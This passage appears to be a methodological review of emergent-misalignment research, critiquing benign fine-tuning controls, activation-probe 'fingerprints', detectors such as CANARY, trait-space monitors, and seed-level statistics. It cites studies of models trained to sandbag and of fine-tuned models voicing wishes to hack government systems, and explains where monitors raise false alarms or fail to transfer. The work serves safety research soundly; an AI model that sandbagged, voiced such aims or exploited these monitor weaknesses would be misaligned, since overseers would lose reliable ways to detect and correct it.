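Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini with the same cut-off raised the rate for unpopular tastes from 3.72% to 8.02%. That 4.3-point increase is about as large as the effect under study.

The replication also lacks the original posts' controls. Gupta and colleagues report no misalignment rate for Llama before training, and none after training on popular tastes or ordinary answers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented on Bostock's post that fine-tuning on benign data can cause 1–2% misalignment on these tests. Fine-tuning in general may therefore account for part of the 5.88% and 4.52% rates.

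### What the small rates can explain

Gupta and colleagues compare their results with a rate of 4.01% after training on malicious code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) reported that figure in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original insecure code. They used the same judge as Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, with weighted scores, but a different model and 24 test prompts (each of the eight questions in three formats).

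The denominators also seem to differ. Kaczér and colleagues report 25.29% misalignment for wrong legal advice, with 22.67% of answers incoherent. Dividing 25.29% by the 77.33% of answers that were coherent gives 32.7%, the rate Gupta and colleagues found among coherent answers when they rescored that model. The 4.01% for code therefore appears to be a share of all answers. As a share of coherent answers, it would be about 4.95%, between the two benign-shift rates.

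Insecure code is a weak standard of comparison for ordinary chat models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in these families, emergent misalignment from insecure code appears only in the versions specialised for coding. A benign dataset could therefore match the effect of insecure code on an ordinary chat model while causing little misalignment.

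Kaczér and colleagues also trained controls on harmless answers from the same subjects. The table gives misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate was 0.08% before fine-tuning. Each rate comes from a single run, and the last column is calculated from the other columns and the share of incoherent answers.

| Subject | After harmless answers | After harmful answers | After harmful answers, coherent only |
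|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 4.95% |
| Legal advice | 0.33% | 25.29% | 32.7% |
| Medical advice | 0.00% | 19.75% | 22.2% |
| Security advice | 0.12% | 26.25% | 32.6% |

Secure code accounts for about a third of the rise after insecure code, while correct legal advice accounts for about 1% of the rise after wrong legal advice. Adding a benign-shift run would split the rise further. If $S$, $B$ and $H$ are the results for the starting model, the ordinary control and the harmful run, and $U$ is the result for harmless but unusual data, then

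$$H - S = (B - S) + (U - B) + (H - U).$$

The last bracketed term is the effect that remains after allowing for unusual data. Neither group measured $U$ on Qwen2.5-7B. If $U$ were 4% of all answers, it would account for the whole effect of insecure code, but 21 percentage points of the effect of wrong legal advice would remain. The Llama results are therefore good reason to doubt that a rate of 4% or 5% is specific to harmful data, but they cannot explain a rate of 32.7%.

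The benign-shift rate isn't small for every model. GPT-4.1 reached 15.9% after training on unpopular tastes, which would be a large effect for Llama. Dubiński and colleagues found a rate of about 50% when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, though they used only the eight standard questions. A researcher needs to measure the benign-shift rate on the model under study, using the same test for the benign and harmful runs.

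### Three explanations

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not show why harmless data causes misalignment. Unusual data may weaken a model's safeguards whatever its content. Their results partly fit this explanation, since two unrelated datasets had similar effects, one after only 38 steps, but the non-dual answers count against it.

In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, students trained Qwen3-4B on 16,000 answers from a public Anthropic dataset after making changes such as capitalizing all the text, putting it in lower case or removing the punctuation. No change caused significantly more misalignment than training on the unaltered answers. This is weak evidence that such changes are harmless, because the unaltered answers include some bad ones, which the students acknowledge made the dataset a poor choice.

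Another explanation is that the data implies an unpleasant character. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer before its chat training. Someone who answers "dog poo" when asked what they might find on a pavement may be more likely than average to give rude or reckless answers to other questions. Fine-tuning on such answers could make the model imitate that sort of person more often. This would explain why the non-dual answers, which are strange but not crude, did less damage. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* also interprets its results as a change of character, and reports that profanity and insecure code produced different changes.

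Some of the measured misalignment could also come from the scoring, if judge models' scores depend on style. The profanity post reports that judges gave lower scores to answers containing profanity even when told to assess only the content. The usual alignment prompt may make this worse, because it says the model might be harmful and instructs the judge not to miss any harmful cases.

The Georgia Tech students saw this problem after training Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. Several of the models looked misaligned under the standard judge prompt. But some of the flagged answers had only drifted into fiction or were written in SQL, a database language. Another wrongly told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, an error the students attributed to lost knowledge. When they described the training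 data to the judge and told it to discount such cases, the misalignment rates fell, leaving only traces for the finance and fiction datasets.

Jan Betley replied that these errors matter less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing its strength between models. The comparison of 5.88% with 4.01% is about strength, so these errors could distort it. Style can't explain everything, though, because a stated wish to hack into government systems is harmful in any style.

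### Distance from the training data and format

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues ran the starting model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, recording its internal activity at the last token of each. If $h(x)$ is the activity for a test prompt and $c$ the average for the training prompts, the distance is

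$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot c}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the score of its answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the starting models.

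The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may itself make a bad answer more likely. Because all four training datasets were harmful, the correlation doesn't show that the effects of harmless data spread in the same way.

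Li and colleagues' experiment on format did include Woodruff's unpopular tastes. They rewrote these and some bad medical advice as code while keeping the content. For example, a question about music became a request for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind, and the function returned the line about recorder solos. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The code format produced less misalignment for every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5%.

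A difference in format further weakens the comparison between unpopular tastes and insecure code. The unpopular-tastes data is in a chat format, like the test questions, while the insecure code isn't. The code might have caused more misalignment than the tastes if both had been in the same format, so a benign-shift control should match the format of the harmful data.

Li and colleagues also argue against the idea that the model takes on a general evil character. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference in internal activity between its misaligned and aligned answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from training on bad medical advice and on unpopular tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). When the tastes were in code format, the similarity to the medical direction was −0.12. If both versions had taught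 the same bad character, the directions should have stayed close.

They also found that models told to be evil in a system prompt showed no consistent link between distance and evil answers. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates a character that appears equally on every prompt. But the results don't rule out a character that depends on context, because a character learned from conversations about taste could appear mainly in similar conversations, which would produce the same link with distance.

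### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in several experiments.

| Experiment | Unusual data weakens safeguards | Data implies an unpleasant character | Judge reacts to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on odd but pleasant answers with the same starting loss | As much misalignment | Much less misalignment | Depends on whether the judge dislikes the style |
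| Rewrite the test answers in plain prose before judging | Little change | Little change | Rate falls |
| Ask the model for explicitly harmful help | Refuses less often | May still refuse | Refuses as often as before training |
| Train on unpopular tastes that the assistant admits with embarrassment | As much misalignment as with bold statements | Less misalignment | Depends on whether the tone carries over |

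A commenter on Woodruff's post proposed the experiment with embarrassed answers, reasoning that someone who states an unpopular taste with a smirk is trying to provoke, while someone who admits it sheepishly is being honest. Another commenter asked whether the model had learned to be evil or only to give unpopular opinions, and suggested testing this with popular advice that may be bad, such as "follow your passion" when choosing a career. The original Claude model called this advice overrated. A fine-tuned model that still rejected it would be giving an unpopular opinion, while one that began to recommend it might be giving bad advice on purpose.

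The model that rewrites the answers before they are judged might soften harmful advice as well as the style, so a person should compare a sample of the originals with the rewritten versions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses a simpler check, which counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. For Bostock's model, this rule would exclude answers that were merely about excrement but keep those about hacking.

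## Does a detector find harm or only fine-tuning?

Some studies look for signs of harmful training in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They often train a probe to tell a harmfully trained model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it reads a text) from those of its starting model. A successful probe may be detecting something harmful or only fine-tuning. With one harmful model and one starting model, the labels "harmful" and "fine-tuned" apply to the same activations, so testing more prompts can't show which one the probe detects.

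*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses a similar problem in research on grammar, where a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, regardless of what the model's activations contain. It recommends comparing the probe's performance on the real task with its performance on a control task that the probe could learn but the model could not have. In studies of harmful fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned on harmless data can serve as the baseline.

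### Two harmless models that a probe can tell apart

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained an "honest" and a "dishonest" version of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, using the same LoRA settings for both versions of a model. The honest version learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the dishonest version learned plausible wrong answers.

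A linear probe was then used to tell the two versions' activations apart. Its AUC is the probability that a random activation from one version scores higher than a random one from the other, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers of four models, and 0.9997 in the fifth model.

To test whether this reflected dishonesty, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random subsets of data, unrelated to whether answers were honest. A new probe distinguished the two versions with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models. So a near-perfect AUC alone is not evidence that a probe has found dishonesty. Zolfaghari calls the mark left by training a "fingerprint".

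Zolfaghari then compared the fingerprint with the honesty signal by measuring the cosine similarity between the direction that separates the two control versions and the direction that separates the honest and dishonest versions. The table also gives the average absolute cosine for two random directions, which is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ for activations with $d$ dimensions.

| Model | AUC for the two control versions, layer 1 | Cosine with honesty direction | Cosine for random directions | Rise in honesty probe's log-loss |
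|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 10.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.994 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.992 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 23.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 3.7% |

The last column shows the results after Zolfaghari removed the fingerprint direction from the activations. Log-loss rises when a probe assigns a lower probability to the right label, so it can show a change even when the AUC stays at its maximum. Zolfaghari concludes that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely but not entirely separate.

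The low cosines are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and four of the five measured values are about three times what chance would give. More importantly, the fingerprint came from a different pair of training runs. The honest and dishonest versions may have their own fingerprint in another direction, which this comparison would miss. A better test would train several honest and dishonest pairs, fit the probe on some of them and apply it to the rest.

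This kind of transfer can fail. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) studies models trained to underperform on purpose. It reports that a probe trained against the starting model also flagged about 99% of examples from harmlessly trained models. It also reports that a probe trained against a matched benign model did not transfer reliably to new seeds.

A fingerprint might also explain an odd pair of results in Zolfaghari's study. The honesty probe transferred almost perfectly to MMLU exam questions in four models, but its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions in all five. Zolfaghari attributes the fall to the probe's dependence on wording. But the rewording test used retrained models, whose LoRA settings may have differed from the original ones because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment. If the probe came from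 the original models, a fingerprint specific to them could have disappeared with the retraining.

### The data leak

Zolfaghari's first fingerprint results were suspiciously close to perfect, partly because of an error in the test. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the activations into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Some activations were identical or nearly identical, which can happen when answers are short or follow a template. A random split puts two such copies in different parts about 80% of the time, and the probe can then label one correctly by matching it to the other.

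Zolfaghari confirmed this by searching for bit-for-bit identical activations and checking which parts contained them. A grouped split fixed the leak by keeping all copies of an activation in the same part. The AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 comes from the corrected test, so the leak doesn't explain the fingerprint. Grouping by question in the honest and dishonest comparison also made little difference, lowering the AUC by at most 0.019.

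### Why harmless training is so easy to detect

A probe can detect a very small change if the change is consistent. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's activations by 0.1 along some direction on every prompt. If activations normally vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is about 0.53, barely better than chance. If the standard deviation is only 0.03, the same shift gives an AUC of about 0.99. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and training can fit the probe to the direction where the shift is largest relative to the normal variation.

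Narrow training tends to produce this sort of constant shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. This happened with harmless topics too, as when a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes responded to a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

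Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. All the examples share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping that topic active all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, and broad chat training left little or no trace. A benign control for a detector should therefore be as narrow as the harmful data. If the harmful run covers only medicine and the control is trained on a broad dataset like Alpaca, the detector may be responding to the narrowness of the training rather than to harm.

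### CANARY's test for harmful content

Zolfaghari's control asks whether two harmless runs differ. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, asks whether harmless training sets off a detector meant for harmful training. The detector runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10 to 30 prompts and takes the difference between their activations at the last token. A sparse autoencoder splits this difference into features, and the detector discards those that mostly reflect style. If $\widehat{\Delta h}(x)$ is what remains for prompt $x$, the score is

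$$S(x) = \lVert \widehat{\Delta h}(x) \rVert^2.$$

The detector raises an alarm if the average score is well above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical data in which 1% to 20% of the examples gave harmful advice. Two comparison conditions used either a benign legal persona or random tokens at the same rates. The detector's AUC was 1.000 at every rate for harmful advice and about 0.5 for the persona and the random tokens.

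These results can be consistent with Zolfaghari's because the two methods measure different things. Suppose one harmless run changes two features by (3, 0) and another changes them by (0, 3). A probe trained on these runs can separate them perfectly, but CANARY gives both a score of 9. Two harmless models can therefore differ internally without CANARY flagging either one. False alarms matter more to a detector's users, while Zolfaghari's control matters more for a claim that a probe has found a representation of dishonesty.

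Parekh's test of harmful content is small, covering one model with half a billion parameters and two kinds of harmless data. Neither kind contained unusual but harmless medical advice, so the detector may respond to strange medical answers whether or not they are dangerous. Parekh also checked the models' outputs with a method that amplifies differences from the starting model. At contamination rates of 7.5% and above, harmful training produced harmful answers to 13.3–26.7% of 30 prompts, and the other two conditions produced none. With 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

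The numbers behind the 1% result are also inconsistent. Parekh estimates that the score rises by about 25 as the harmful share goes from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 0.59. At 1%, the rise would be 0.25, or 0.4 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.62. But the paper reports a gap of 3.28 standard deviations at 1%, and the gap hardly changes up to 20%. The score therefore doesn't seem to increase with the amount of harmful data as Parekh assumes.

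CANARY also worked less well on some other models. Its AUC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores varied much more after clean training. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted CANARY as a baseline for their own detector and measured average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.73 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are far below the perfect scores on the smaller Qwen model, though the adaptation may have weakened CANARY. The method also needs a trusted copy of the starting model, and Parekh leaves tests on models with 70 billion parameters or more to future work.

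### Controls that share the harmful run's prompts

Bao and colleagues test a model without prompts by examining the change in its weights. They train reference models on harmful compliance, refusals and ordinary helpful answers, then measure which references a new model's weight change most resembles.

The matched control uses the same harmful prompts, harmless examples, order and seed in both runs, but one model learns to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learns to refuse them. The detector separated the two kinds of run with an average AUC of 0.988. The size of the weight change alone gave an AUC of 0.744, so the detector measures more than the amount of training. Training the second model to give safe, helpful answers to the same prompts would be a harder test, because refusal is the opposite of the behaviour the detector is meant to find and the reference set already includes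 refusals.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) used secure code as the control. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction of the average difference in activations between the starting model and a model fine-tuned on insecure code separated the two with 99.6% accuracy. The same procedure with a model fine-tuned on secure code gave 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data.

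That result is surprisingly clean compared with Zolfaghari's. If two sets of activations are projected onto the difference between their averages, the gap between their average projections equals the length of that difference. An effect of 0.0 would mean that training on secure code barely moved the average activation. This could happen if the control learned almost nothing or if the software failed to load its trained weights. Because there is only one secure-code model, researchers should rule out both explanations before relying on the contrast.

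In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test. They measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each of four models, they fitted a monitor on runs from four datasets to predict the misalignment rate from these seven measurements. It flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate is above 6%.

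They then froze the monitors and tested them on a new dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. For the control, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to every prompt. They ran three seeds for each combination of model and answer type, for a total of 24 runs. The table gives the measured and predicted misalignment rates at the end of training.

| Model | Dangerous answers, measured | Dangerous answers, predicted | Safe answers, measured | Safe answers, predicted |
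|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Fine-tuning on the safe answers also moved the activations, 72% as far as the dangerous answers did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, so a detector based on distance alone could easily have raised false alarms. Across all checkpoints, the frozen monitors, which used the whole pattern of changes, flagged 2 of 216 safe ones and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones, but four of those misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

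The good result depends partly on the type of monitor. Those figures come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A linear version flagged 24.5% of the safe checkpoints, including all of Mistral's. Longer harmless training also caused false alarms. On runs with 5,000 Alpaca examples, a version that combined the seven measurements with the step number flagged 95% of Llama's checkpoints. A simpler alarm, based on overall movement and the step number, flagged at most 2.8% for any model.

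### What a convincing study would include

Testing a detector requires several harmless runs for each model it covers, with different seeds and kinds of data. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts as the harmful data tests whether the detector responds to the topic, and training on harmless but unusual answers tests whether it responds to novelty. Some runs should also be longer than the harmful ones, since the Alpaca results show that a detector can pass a matched test and still fail on longer ordinary training. Reporting how well the same method separates two harmless runs would show how much of its accuracy could come from a fingerprint of the individual run.

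The number of runs matters more than the number of prompts. If a detector flags none of $n$ independent harmless runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Nghiem and colleagues' monitors flagged none of the 12 safe runs at the final checkpoint, but with so few runs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 22% (95% upper confidence bound). Lowering that bound below 5% would require 59 safe runs with none flagged. Testing one harmless model on hundreds of prompts can't replace those runs, because the results would all come from a single training run.

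All activations from one training run should go on the same side of the data split, as should all versions of a question and any duplicates. At least one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset should be held out of the detector's development, and the researcher should fix the alarm threshold before testing on them. Fitting a probe to the starting model and then freezing it, as in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, also prevents the probe from learning features specific to one training run. Harmless training can still shift a frozen probe's scores, so the probe needs the same benign controls.

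## What a difference between the runs can be attributed to

If three harmful runs average 60% harmful compliance and three benign controls average 25%, the content contrast is 35 points. The claim that harmful content caused this difference combines two claims, and the experiment supports one more strongly than the other.

One possible conclusion is that swapping the datasets caused the gap. This is well supported if both runs used the same training recipe. The researcher chose which data each run received, the starting model and the test were identical, and averaging over seeds removes much of the random variation. If the gap is well outside the remaining noise, only the data can explain it.

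The other claim is that harmfulness was the part of the data that mattered. Let $Y(h, f)$ be the average result of training on data whose harmfulness is $h$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and whose other features, such as length and layout, are $f$. If the harmful set has features $f_H$ and the control has features $f_B$, the contrast is

$$C = Y(1, f_H) - Y(0, f_B) = \big[Y(1, f_H) - Y(0, f_H)\big] + \big[Y(0, f_H) - Y(0, f_B)\big].$$

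The first bracket is the effect of harmfulness with everything else unchanged, and the second is the effect of the other features when the data is harmless. The difference between the two runs gives only the sum of these effects. Anyone who attributes the whole sum to harmfulness is assuming that the second bracket is close to zero, either because the datasets match in their other features or because any differences in those features don't affect this test.

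A run on harmless data with all the other features of the harmful set would measure $Y(0, f_H)$ directly. If it scored 12 points above the ordinary control in the example, harmfulness would account for 23 of the 35 points. Nobody can build that dataset perfectly. A harmless reply to a request for bomb-making instructions has to refuse or change the subject, so it can't have the same form as a compliant one. Harmful answers are also unfamiliar to a chat model partly because its safety training made them improbable, so their novelty can't be fully separated from their harmfulness.

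### What usually differs between the datasets

Format can matter a great deal. Compliance rose about fourfold when He and colleagues rewrote the same harmless answers as lists.

Even when every prompt matches, a difference in answer length can look like a powerful effect of good advice, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in their own experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*. They took 6,000 financial questions that already had risky answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, the safe answers and the risky answers again. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and in one version of the experiment the second round of risky training failed to bring it back.

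But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made each safe answer about as many tokens long as its risky counterpart, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky data could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The evidence comes from one base model and eight test questions, so the size of the length effect is uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that runs with identical prompts can differ in more than whether the answers are safe.

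Differences in novelty and refusals are harder to notice by reading a few examples. Each moved the score by about ten points, novelty in the experiment on wrong trivia answers and refusals in the one on Alpaca with added refusals, so either could produce a sizeable content contrast with no change in harmfulness.

The two runs may also change the weights by different amounts. Rao and colleagues recorded smaller gradients when training on safe answers than on risky ones. Bao and colleagues could partly distinguish harmful runs from ordinary benign ones by the size of the weight change alone, with an average AUC of 0.71. The harmful runs tended to change the weights more, although the overlap was large. Correcting for this difference could remove part of the effect under study, so it is better to report the size of each weight change alongside the comparison between the runs.

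Harmfulness combines several properties. Bad medical advice is inaccurate as well as dangerous, and an answer that recommends it with confidence is also misleading. Wrong maths answers endanger nobody, but they still caused misalignment in GPT-4o. Even if the benign and harmful datasets matched perfectly on length, layout and novelty, the comparison would not show which aspect of the harmful answers caused the misalignment.

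### What each control allows

The table applies when both arms use the same recipe and test, each arm is run with several seeds, and the harmful runs score clearly higher. The first row is an exception because the starting model has no fine-tuning recipe.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What still varies | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Original weights and test | Everything about the fine-tuning | This dataset, trained with this recipe, raised the score |
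| Own answers | Recipe and, if the researcher reuses them, the prompts | Content, style and novelty of the answers; size of the weight change | The training procedure alone does not explain the rise |
| General instruction data | Recipe and number of examples | Subject, type of request, format, length, novelty, refusals | The harmful set does more damage than this sample of ordinary instructions |
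| Same-domain data | Recipe, subject and broad format | Individual prompts; content, length and novelty of the answers | Training on this subject and format alone does not explain the rise |
| Same-prompt data | Recipe and every prompt | Content, length, layout and novelty of the answers | The difference in answers caused the gap |
| Harmless unusual data | Recipe and, if measured, the initial loss | Subject, format and the way in which the data is unusual | This kind of unusual data does not explain the whole rise |

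The same-prompt control is the best main control because it supports the most specific conclusion about the data. A third arm with the same prompts and odd but harmless answers would help separate the effect of harmfulness from that of strangeness, especially if the odd answers had the same initial loss as the harmful ones.

Testing the starting model is still useful with any of these controls, because a difference between two fine-tuned models doesn't show which one changed. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the original GPT-4o, a version fine-tuned on secure code and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. Higher scores are better on every test in the table. Machiavelli tests how a model behaves in text-based games, and StrongREJECT measures how often it refuses harmful requests.

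| Test | Start | Secure code | Insecure code | Insecure minus start | Insecure minus secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% | −24.5 | −23.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | −12.0 | −19.5 |
| Machiavelli | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% | −17.7 | −13.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Fine-tuning on secure code improved truthfulness by 7.5 points, so the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models on TruthfulQA is much larger than the insecure-code model's drop from its score before fine-tuning. On Machiavelli, secure code also did some damage, so the gap is smaller than the drop. Insecure code greatly increased deception but hardly affected refusal on StrongREJECT, so the conclusion applies only to particular outcomes.

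### Why the benign shift is not a fixed cost

The benign shift is the change from the starting model to the control. A researcher can measure it once and subtract it from every harmful run only if harmful content adds the same amount whatever the training recipe. In the invented results below, that amount varies with the recipe.

| | Benign control | Harmful run | Content contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
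| Low learning rate | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| High learning rate | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is

$$(60 - 20) - (10 - 5) = 35 \text{ points}.$$

Both contrasts are correct. Harmful content adds 5 points under the low-rate recipe and 40 under the high-rate recipe, and the average of 22.5 describes neither. Mixing the rows gives worse answers. Subtracting the low-rate control from the high-rate harmful run gives 55 points, but the higher rate causes 15 of those even with harmless data. Subtracting the high-rate control from the low-rate harmful run gives −10, which would wrongly imply that the harmful data made the model safer.

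Some interactions appear only because compliance is measured in percentages. If benign training already takes compliance to 95%, harmful content can't add more than 5 points. Comparing odds instead can show whether such a ceiling explains the interaction. In the invented example, harmful data multiplies the odds of compliance by 2.1 at the low rate and by 6 at the high rate, so the interaction remains.

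The effect of the training data probably depends on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually grows as training loss falls, so a harmful run with a low learning rate could end before much misalignment appears. Consistent with this, a much lower learning rate in Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment removed about three-quarters of the gap between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code.

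The benign shift also depends on the starting model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports using one recipe to fine-tune several models on Dolly, along with pruned versions from which the researchers had removed some weights. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.300 after training and the pruned version scored 0.036. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the scores were 0.224 and 0.153. Harmfulness after training on the same harmless data therefore differed between the models, and pruning lowered it more for Llama than for Qwen.

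Detecting an interaction requires runs that vary both factors. In their work on weight changes, for example, Bao and colleagues tested whether their detector's score followed the number of harmful examples or their share of the dataset. They trained on sets of 50, 100 and 200 examples with harmful shares from 0 to 100%, using five seeds for each combination and 100 steps for every run. Quadrupling the size of the set at a fixed share changed the score by less than 0.02 on average. Share alone accounted for 92–97% of the variation in the score, and count alone for 61–76%. They measured a detector's score rather than the model's behaviour, but the design would work equally well for learning rate and harmful content.

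Four cells with three seeds each take 12 runs. If that is too many, the researcher can still report the contrast for the one recipe tested, without generalizing it to others.

### The training run as the unit of analysis

All the answers from a fine-tuned model come from the same weights. If an unlucky seed produces a bad model, asking it another thousand questions measures that bad model more precisely and reveals nothing about what a different seed would have produced. With $n$ runs per arm and $q$ independently sampled answers from each, the variance of an arm's average is roughly

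$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{nq}.$$

More answers shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Only more runs reduce both.

Suppose each arm has three seeds, each model gives 1,200 answers, and the average rates are 30% and 20%. Treating the 7,200 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 12 points for the gap. Now suppose that the runs within each arm have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correct calculation uses six results, one per run:

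$$10 \pm 2.78 \times 5\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 10 \pm 11.3.$$

The interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because six runs leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the spread. The best estimate is still a 10-point effect, but the data are compatible with no effect and with a 20-point effect.

| Seeds per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for a 10-point gap |
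|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | −12 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.1 points | −1 to 21 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 3 to 17 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 5 to 15 |

Three seeds are enough for the large gaps common in this field, but not for a gap of 10 points unless results vary less between runs than in this example.

Using the same seeds in both arms allows a paired analysis, based on the difference within each pair. But three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 4.30. In this example, pairing would narrow the interval only if the correlation between the two arms' scores were above about 0.58. Shared seeds may not produce a correlation that high, because the two runs in a pair train on different text from the first step.

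The spread between runs is often larger than researchers expect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study outside safety research, varied only the seed and kept the data, settings and benchmark the same. Its models always output the most probable next token, so none of the variation came from randomness in the answers. The variation between training runs was still about twice the usual sampling error. The study calls this spread the result of "doing nothing at all", and any claimed effect has to stand out against it.

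Scores also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports five runs of one benchmark on the same models, with answers sampled at random. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting ones. A noise estimate from the starting model could therefore understate the noise in a fine-tuned model's score.

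Schreiber and Goldstein tested for significance by comparing completions, separately for each seed. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code model was 0.33 points less aligned than the secure-code model on one seed ($p = 0.057$) and 0.37 points more aligned on the other ($p = 0.038$). If completions are the unit of analysis, the second result is a significant benefit of insecure code. The opposite result on the first seed makes it more likely that the difference arose by chance in training.

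Checking whether each seed passes a significance threshold can also hide an effect. Llama-3.1-70B had gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 points, and Schreiber and Goldstein classed its misalignment as inconsistent because the first gap had a $p$-value of 0.051. Across the 11 open models with results on both seeds, the pooled standard deviation of the gap between seeds is about 0.53 points. If that figure held for every model, the 95% interval for a two-seed average would be about ±0.8. Llama-3.1-70B, with an average of 1.5, would be clearly above zero, and so would DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, another "inconsistent" model, with 1.8. Qwen3-235B, one of the two models classed as consistent, averaged only 1.1. The assumption of equal spread is doubtful, since the two seeds differed by 0.04 points for one model and 1.36 for another, but the pooled estimate still seems a better guide than testing each seed separately.

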